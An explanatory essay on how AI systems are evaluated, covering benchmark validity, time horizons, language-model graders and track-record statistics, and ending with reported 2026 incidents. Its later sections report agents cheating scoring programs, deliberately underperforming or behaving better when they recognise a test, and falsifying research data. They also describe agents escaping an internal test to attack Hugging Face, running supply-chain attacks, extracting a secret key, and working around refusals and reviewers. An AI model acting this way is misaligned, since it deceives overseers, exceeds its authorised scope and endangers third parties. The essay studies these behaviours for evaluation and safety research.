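
People can also underestimate a machine. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws a lesson from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently knew that things fall but had poor control of their hands.

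Firestone argues that researchers should make the same kind of allowance for machines, and describes three ways of doing it, all from work on programs that label pictures:

- Give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph, too small for people to see, can make a program call a cat a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program and looked for changes that would still fool it. The altered cats then looked doglike to people as well.
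- Give people the machine's limitation. A program had labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one learns that it had to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each of them. People's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture collapses below a certain patch size, while programs seemed to get worse gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches to suit people. With patches selected to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

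A fair test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language, and he still never learned its grammar. In Firestone's machine example, a study found that nine image-recognition networks could hardly do better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The study attributed this to their design, in which signals travel only forwards. That explanation now looks less secure, because Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

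*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. It defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. A test can be unfair in several ways, such as by requiring a skill it isn't meant to measure. Some models do badly when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, yet they assign a higher probability to the correct one. A test can also be unfair because it gives people more help than models. In one comparison, people beat the models on complicated sentences, but only the people had received training and feedback. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

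A model may also need more computation to answer correctly. Many models do much better on hard problems if they can write out intermediate steps, much as students do better with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf tried an experimental model that repeats its internal calculations before it answers. They gave it a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, and it had to work out which were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured the wrong answer, "jars", but after more it favoured the right one, "glow sticks".

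This approach can let someone explain away any failure by blaming the conditions. In the cases above, researchers changed the condition they suspected, and performance improved. An excuse that hasn't been tested this way deserves much less weight. Fairness also matters most when the goal is to compare minds, but a hospital with blurry scans needs to know how well a diagnostic program reads blurry scans, even if that test may be unfair to the program.

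### Memorised answers and deliberate failure

A machine can also pass a test without the competence the test is meant to measure, most simply because the answers were in its training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 per cent of a test's questions and can solve half of the others. It scores 70 per cent, but on new questions of the same kind it would score 50. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a single accuracy figure can't separate reasoning from recall. They offer no data of their own, but their remedy of varying the test conditions is sensible, and other researchers have tried it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically.

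A program can also exploit unintended patterns in the way people wrote the questions. Davis describes a collection of sentence pairs in which the task was to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Paid workers had written the second sentences and had fallen into habits, such as often just adding "not" to write a contradiction. Programs could therefore get a fair share of the answers right from the second sentence alone. The usual precaution, testing a program on examples held back from its training, did not help because those examples had the same patterns.

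All of this assumes that the test-taker is trying. Millière and Rathkopf mention that an animal may fail to remove a mark it sees in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark. A language model might fail on purpose if its training gave it an aim that a low score would serve, and it might try hard except when it recognises a test. Its developer may also have a motive for a low score. Kearns quotes the European Union's AI Act, which puts a general-purpose model in a more heavily regulated class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged partly by benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

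Testers can easily detect a test-taker who deliberately gets too many answers wrong. Someone who knows nothing will get about half of 100 two-option questions right, and has about one chance in 25,000 of getting 30 or fewer. A score of 30 therefore suggests that the test-taker knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But a capable machine could hide its ability by answering at random or imitating a weaker machine's mistakes. Testers can try training the machine a little on similar tasks. A leap in its score would suggest that it already had the ability, but they learn much less if the score stays low. One honest success on an unfamiliar problem shows that a machine can do at least that problem, but repeated failure doesn't prove inability.

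### What a benchmark score stands for

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures a quality, such as mathematical ability, that nobody can observe directly. Kearns, whose Oxford thesis applies the idea to language models, notes that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular set of problems. Its score on those problems is evidence of its ability, just as answers to a questionnaire are evidence of someone's personality.

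If several benchmarks all measure mathematical ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on mathematics benchmarks should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores in other subjects, such as history. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, and without it there is no reason to say that the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular.

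The usual way to run both checks is to treat each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities:

score on benchmark i = (weight of ability 1 × ability 1) + (weight of ability 2 × ability 2) + … + error

A computer estimates the weights and abilities from a large table of scores. When Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models, one general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, and they compared this factor to general intelligence in people. Kearns suspects that it measures model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything.

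A table of test results from children aged five to fifteen would have the same problem. Older children would generally read better, do sums better and run faster, so a statistician who didn't know their ages might infer a general ability behind all three. Most of the correlation between the results would disappear if the statistician compared children of the same age.

Kearns's own model does something similar. It lets a language model's size influence its hidden abilities, and lets those abilities influence its scores, with room for error in between:

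ability = (weight × logarithm of size) + what size doesn't explain

He fitted it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of problem, including date calculations and sarcasm detection. It fitted the data better than a statistical model that didn't include size, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on kinds of problem he had left out more accurately than the method computer scientists had been using.

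This is good evidence that many apparent abilities of language models partly reflected their size. The finding may not apply to the newest systems. All the models were open ones on a public leaderboard, which closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't cover reasoning and tool use. Size is also a poorer guide to ability once a model can do better by thinking for longer. Kearns himself doubts that language models form a population in the way people do. Developers may release only the models that do well in private tests, and the available models change quickly. Many are also near-copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac had to cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. The same problems would affect any attempt to validate a bar examination for machines by comparing test scores with later performance.

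### Item response theory

A percentage score treats all questions alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives each question its own difficulty. In the version that Kearns uses, the probability that someone answers a multiple-choice question correctly is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. Take a question with four options, so that c is 0.25, and let a be 1. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has about a 63 per cent chance. Someone two units more able has 91 per cent, and someone two units less able has 34.

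θ is useful because it doesn't depend on which questions a person happened to get. If examiners know the difficulty of every question, they can measure two candidates' abilities on the same scale even when the candidates took different exams.

The formula assumes that a single number, θ, accounts for everything a candidate does. Two questions that are equally sharp and equally easy to guess must therefore come in the same order of difficulty for everyone. This is roughly true of people sitting a school science test. It was not true of Davis's program, for which the melting iron question was easier than the watermelon question, so no value of θ fits that program if the difficulties come from schoolchildren. Researchers can estimate new difficulties from machines' answers, and the formula may then fit machines quite well, but θ becomes an ability relative to other machines and no longer indicates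 what a person with the same score could do.

The formula also helps testers detect memorised answers and deliberate failure. Both can lead a machine to answer hard questions correctly and easy ones wrongly, which is very improbable under the formula for any θ. This pattern is a reason to investigate, though the machine may just be unlike those whose answers were used to estimate the questions' difficulty.

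### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's results, assuming that the model's chance of success falls steadily as the logarithm of the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. This means that METR expected the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person that long, not that the model worked for nearly five hours.

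Few people would hand over work on those terms, so METR also gives the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.5 it was only 27 minutes. These two points fix the whole curve, which comes out as

odds of success = (4 h 49 min / length of task)^0.585

so that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The last three rows of the table come from this formula and not from METR.

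| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The data can't support the claim that the model is dependable only for jobs that take a person seven seconds. That figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. A model that really fails 3 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of failing no more than once in 100 attempts, so it takes hundreds of short tasks to tell 97 per cent from 99. Task quality also matters at that level, because if one task in fifty has a scoring mistake, no model can reach 99 per cent.

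Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provides direct evidence against that shape. He reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item response theory, and estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for machines. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though elsewhere it rose about as METR assumes. The formula above gives Opus 4.5 a 79 per cent chance of success on half-hour tasks and 95 per cent on two-minute ones, but if Fithian is right, most of that difference may not exist. His result also means that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

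The human times are uncertain. METR has measured times for few of its longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Where people did attempt a task, METR uses the average time of those who succeeded. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, that average is four hours, which is too low for a typical person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

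The estimated speed of progress was much more robust. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Most of these errors cancel when an old model is compared with a new one. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is also half what it should be, and the ratio between the two models' horizons is still correct. An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel. For instance, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

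Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. The models had not changed, but the measured time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and that of Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent, while the horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Most of METR's tasks have also had results that a program can check. Developers can train models by rewarding success on such tasks, so models may be furthest ahead on them. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*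 (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes longer tasks and some that call for judgement. For example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work to argue that models manage much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what a model can do with untidy ones. His claim that the gap is widening is weaker, because employees choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as models improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise slowly even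 when the models are improving quickly.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

A model may also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to get credit for work it hasn't done. Testers then have to decide how to count the run. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and it didn't consider the figures robust. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, so the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress.

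The range is wide because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would still succeed at about a quarter of 71-hour tasks. Raising that success rate to a half would lengthen the horizon to 71 hours, about six times as long. When there are few long tasks, the scoring of a handful of disputed runs can make that difference.

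How to count runs in which a model cheated depends on what the test is meant to measure. A user who wants to know how often the model will deliver what she asked for should count them as failures. That is too strict as a measure of competence, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting them as successes is too generous, because cheating doesn't show that the model could do the work. Excluding them would be fair only if the model cheated no more often on tasks it couldn't do honestly than on tasks it could, which seems unlikely. It would be best to close the loophole and run the task again.

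The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. Firestone's argument gives some support to the higher one, since people playing the games can also keep track of what has happened. Both figures are valid, but a comparison between one company's model in the standard set-up and another's in its own reflects differences in the set-ups as well as the models.

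Some tests of competence reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and it scores a solution by running tests on the code. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer could in principle score as low as 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution may pass even a faulty test, because the test accepts that solution. Among the best models, a higher score could therefore mean that a model remembers more of the original solutions.

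### Language models as graders

Many tasks have no automatic test. A company that uses an AI agent to answer customers' requests has no record of what the agent should have done in each conversation, so it often asks another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) checked whether this method gives the same results as others.

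Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop, has to follow a written policy, and can change records in a database. Its automatic scoring compares the final database with what it should contain. Im ran 2,160 conversations. When a language-model grader judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the automatic scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. Two graders who each passed half of the conversations at random would agree on about 50 per cent. The grader therefore had excellent measurement reliability but, if the automatic scoring is even roughly right, poor validity.

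In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the grader passed it. Two people who labelled 120 of the conversations confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Im compared several graders on those 11, including a simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one took place.

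| Grader | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Language model, with or without the written policy | 10 or 11 |
| Strongest language model | 6 |
| Strongest language model, with the written policy | 0, but it also failed most of the conversations that were correct |
| Simple rule | 0 |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the language models, because the rule uses the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change, and a company with real customers has no such key. The rule also misses many errors. For example, it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking, because a change was due and a change was made. Eleven cases is also a small sample. Still, the language models had the whole conversation, and most of the time they failed to detect that the agent had done something it wasn't allowed to do.

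Automatic scoring also misses some failures. Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17 per cent of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though its final state was correct. For instance, an agent might cancel the right booking without checking the customer's identity.

A company that changes its grading method may be measuring something else, even if both methods produce a figure called "success rate". The automatic reviewers of the AI agents' research papers did better than Im's graders, since they raised many of the same complaints as the human authors. But a reviewer can find most of a paper's faults on the page. To catch the forbidden cancellation, a grader has to compare what the agent did with what the policy allowed, because a pleasant conversation contains no hint that anything is wrong. A company can find out how often its grader misses such cases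 by having people check a random sample of the conversations, including plenty that the grader passed.

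## What conduct and track records show about trustworthiness

A company that checks a sample of its AI agent's conversations may find one forbidden cancellation among hundreds of correct ones. If a human employee had knowingly broken the rule, her manager might let that one case outweigh all the rest. When judging her ability, he would probably give more weight to a success, because solving one very hard problem shows that she can solve hard problems even if she fails at a few easier ones.

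### One success and one breach

In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained this difference by arguing that people see a lack of ability as a limit on what someone can do. A good basketball player sometimes misses a slam dunk, but a bad one never makes it, so a successful dunk is strong evidence of skill and a miss is weak evidence against it. People see honesty, on the other hand, as a limit on what someone will do. Dishonest people tell the truth whenever it suits them, but people assume that an honest person won't cheat at all. One act of cheating is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while one honest act is weak evidence of honesty.

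*Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) tested predictions from the theory on 32 short scenarios and found that people judged moral behaviour more extremely than ability. The asymmetry doesn't extend to every virtue. People often put an unkind remark down to a bad mood or provocation and wait for more evidence. The asymmetry therefore seems to fit ability and integrity better than benevolence, the third ground for trust in Mayer and colleagues' model.

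Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, used the theory to predict how people can win back trust. They showed 200 students a filmed interview with a tax accountant and asked them to act as the manager who might hire her. In the film, the recruiter says that the accountant's former colleagues accuse her of filing a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it intentionally. She then either apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. (In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation alone had lowered every rating of her.)

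An apology generally restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but a denial worked better when it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues argue that an apology confirms guilt, which damages trust in an accountant only a little if the fault was in her knowledge but a great deal if it was in her character. In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent, and the pattern held for four of the five measures of trust. When the ruling confirmed that she had filed the false return on purpose, most ratings were hardly any higher if she had confessed at once than if she had lied about it, so she had little incentive to confess.

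Neither experiment found the predicted pattern in the fifth measure, how competent the students thought she was. The experiments therefore support the theory's claim about integrity better than its claim about ability. The students were also judging a stranger on one alleged mistake, so the experiments show little about how a colleague of ten years would react.

People can have good reason to give more weight to successes when judging competence and to misconduct when judging honesty. Suppose a good locksmith opens a difficult lock within ten minutes 70 per cent of the time, and a bad one 1 per cent of the time. One success multiplies the odds that a locksmith is good by 70, whereas one failure multiplies the odds that he is bad by only 3.3. Now suppose an honest bookkeeper steals from her firm in one year out of 1,000, and a dishonest one in one year out of five. A theft multiplies the odds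 that she is dishonest by 200. A year without a theft multiplies the odds that she is honest by only 1.25, and ten such years multiply them by about nine. If auditors were watching her throughout, those ten years are even weaker evidence of honesty.

Given numbers like these, it makes sense to judge competence mainly by someone's best performance and integrity mainly by their worst. But a patient needs a surgeon who usually succeeds, and one brilliant operation isn't enough evidence of that. Likewise, someone's worst act should count against their integrity only if it was a real breach. A bookkeeper who puts a payment in the wrong column has made a mistake, and anyone who calls it theft will confidently draw the wrong conclusion about the bookkeeper's integrity.

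People seem less forgiving of incompetence in machines than in people. Devitt suggests that a single error can destroy trust in a program that had performed well, as when Google's image software mistook wavy lines for a starfish. This reaction is somewhat reasonable, because no person who can recognise a starfish would make that mistake, so the program must have been recognising something else. Her other example is the first death in a Tesla driving on autopilot, which drew far more attention than the many fatal mistakes of human drivers. One crash is little evidence of whether the car crashes more often than human drivers do.

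Judging integrity by the worst act also needs adjusting for machines, because one model may do as many tasks as an enormous staff. A model that breaks its limits in one task out of 100,000 will do so about ten times in a million tasks. Nearly every widely used model would fail a test that allowed no breaches, so the test wouldn't distinguish good models from bad ones. Evaluators have to measure how often breaches happen and how serious they are.

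### What a clean record can show

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record. Claiming at most one failure in 10,000 on this basis requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record, but this doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

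By this rule, the surgeon who lost none of fifty patients could still have a death rate of about 6 per cent. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs some 47,000 trials, rather than 30,000, to support the same claim of one in 10,000.

The rule also works only if somebody notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures it would catch, so the bound on the rate of all failures doubles to 6/n. Without the written policy, even the strongest grader in Im's study missed more than half of the forbidden changes, so a company relying on it alone would need more than twice as many clean conversations as the rule suggests.

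The tests in a track record may also not be independent. A thousand nearly identical requests may amount to one test repeated, because a model that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest. Success on all of them is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of requests.

### The safety record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would need only about 3.9 million miles without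 one.

Later studies have mostly compared these more common outcomes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, though serious injuries were too rare for a precise estimate. Waymo's own researchers did the study, but it was peer reviewed, and outsiders can check the crashes against reports the company must file with the government.

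Crash rates are harder to measure for human drivers, because many never report a crash to the police. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., 2023), a study for the American road safety agency, estimated that police records miss about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries and 60 per cent of those that only damage property. Driverless car companies have to report far more of their minor crashes than human drivers do.

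Suppose that over the same distance, police record 100 injury crashes by human drivers and a company reports 25 by its self-driving cars. The cars seem to have 75 per cent fewer crashes. If the police missed 32 per cent of the human crashes, there were really about 147, and the cars had 83 per cent fewer. The correction changes the size of the benefit but not the conclusion. Now suppose that police record 100 human crashes with only property damage and the company reports 125. The cars seem to have 25 per cent more crashes. But if the police missed 60 per cent of the human crashes, there were really 250, and the cars had half as many. A claim about minor crashes can therefore depend entirely on an estimate of how many the police missed. Serious injuries are much better evidence because they are hard to conceal.

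Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles could not have ruled out a death rate nearly five times the human one. But a car that causes far fewer serious injuries is unlikely to cause more deaths, so it would be unreasonable to ignore the rest of the evidence. Waymo's cars have since driven much further, and as the miles add up, it matters more whether future driving will be similar. Kusano and colleagues' data came from ordinary streets in four warm American cities, and do little to show how the cars would handle a motorway in heavy snow. Waymo also keeps changing the software, so the cars' future software will always be slightly different from the software used to build the record.

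### When the future doesn't resemble the trials

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour to show how much this assumption matters. An object is "grue" if it is green and is examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined later will be blue.

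Devitt based her robot, which switches to a secret objective on a preset date, on this example. A tester can compare two hypotheses, that the robot is safe and that it is safe only until 2025. Before 2025, both give every clean test the same probability, so a clean test doesn't change the odds between them. A million more clean tests before that date wouldn't change the odds either, so the 3/n rule offers no protection here.

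Nobody worries that emeralds will turn blue, because people know something about why they are green, and the chemistry doesn't depend on when the emeralds are examined. Similarly, to dismiss the worry that a robot's behavior will change, a tester needs to know how the robot works, or at least who built it and what they had to gain.

A machine could behave well only while someone is testing it. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. Repeating the same kind of laboratory test would have kept producing clean results. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

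### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to do so. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that awareness of a test reduced covert rule-breaking and that unawareness increased it.

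Together with the effect on behaviour, the rise gives a reason to suspect that test results understate misconduct outside tests. It doesn't show that the model was plotting, or that it behaved differently in every test it recognised. Many tests are obviously artificial, and a sensible person would notice too. Some of the rise may also have occurred because the model had become more inclined to write down suspicions it would have had anyway.

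Newer models mention tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained what harm false data would do.

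The 3/n rule puts the rate in those further runs below about 0.015 per cent. If Astra had recognised half of them as tests and the tester discarded those, the bound would only double. But nobody knows which runs to discard, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model did and puts less incriminating information in it. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

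In a more realistic test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, recreated each situation partway through, and let Astra continue with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 tasks (0.063 per cent), compared with 73 (0.135 per cent) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

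That is better evidence than an invented scenario, and it makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to models getting better at recognising tests. The evidence still depends on models writing down their suspicions and the monitor catching misconduct. At a rate of 0.063 per cent, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. If an agent thinks the computers it is using aren't real, it may see no harm in damaging them. This possibility makes several incidents from 2026 harder to interpret.

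### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal security tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

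Because the agents were communicating, one agent's decision could affect hundreds of others. The 700 participants may therefore be closer to one event than to 700, and the 58 per cent figure should not be read as a breach rate. Containment clearly failed, since the agents could reach each other and the outside world, but having that access doesn't explain why they used it. Another company's systems were not part of the problems OpenAI had given them to solve. On the behavioural definition of integrity, leaving the authorised task counts against the agents even if OpenAI made it easy.

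Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs of two security challenges. Some of the actions were aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that they all belonged to a few connected behaviours, so 19 in 122 isn't a breach rate either.

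AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to find out what they are capable of. This made containment weak by design. It is also unclear how far the models recognised that they were dealing with real people. An agent that deceives a real person it believes to be imaginary may have shown bad judgement rather than bad faith, but the person is just as much at risk.

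### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI simulated this kind of situation to get something closer to a rate. The agent faced a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI counted how often the agent completed a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people's programs depend on. The agent could not reach any real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

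AISI measured these percentages with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off, so an ordinary user wouldn't see these rates. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. A count of completed attacks also depends on competence as well as integrity, because an agent that attacks out-of-scope targets and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra could therefore come from greater skill, although AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity in general.

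An earlier set of results in OpenAI's system card shows how the wording of the instructions affected Astra's behaviour. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. (This is lower than 29.2 per cent, presumably because the set of tests was different.) When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The clearer wording prevented about 97 per cent of the attacks, which suggests that many of them came from a tendency to treat anything that isn't forbidden as allowed.

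Better instructions are worth writing, but the need for them doesn't fully excuse the agent. The parents in Baier's example never told the babysitter not to paint the nursery purple, but they had every right to expect that she wouldn't. Most people would say the same about attacking strangers' software. The two remaining attacks are also harder to blame on wording. With two failures in 500 runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.3 per cent, which is high for an agent that may do thousands of tasks a day.

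Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The vague reply was a flaw in the instructions, but Astra also sometimes took actions it had concluded were out of scope, because they seemed harmless or because no rule expressly forbade them. An employee who reasoned like that would have a problem with integrity, whatever her manager had said.

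AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about its behavior in the real world. AISI has a good reply, which is that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their scope. A model that respects its limits only when it believes its surroundings are real could make the same mistake and exceed those limits in a real environment.

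### Why the tests rank the same two models differently

AISI's results make Astra look much worse than Sol, while most of the tests in OpenAI's system card point the other way.

| What the test counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task while working on very hard security problems | 0% | 55.4% |
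| Worked around a warning or a refusal of access | 19% | 64% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 0% | 5% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's research task | 0.17% | 36% |

OpenAI's interest in its newest model looking good can't be the whole explanation, since Apollo ran the last test and found the largest proportional difference apart from the zeros. It is more likely that conduct in one kind of situation is a poor guide to conduct in another, just as a doctor's accuracy on one case is a poor guide to their accuracy on the next. OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and this training seems to have carried over to the planted target, but less well to AISI's simulation. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero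 in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

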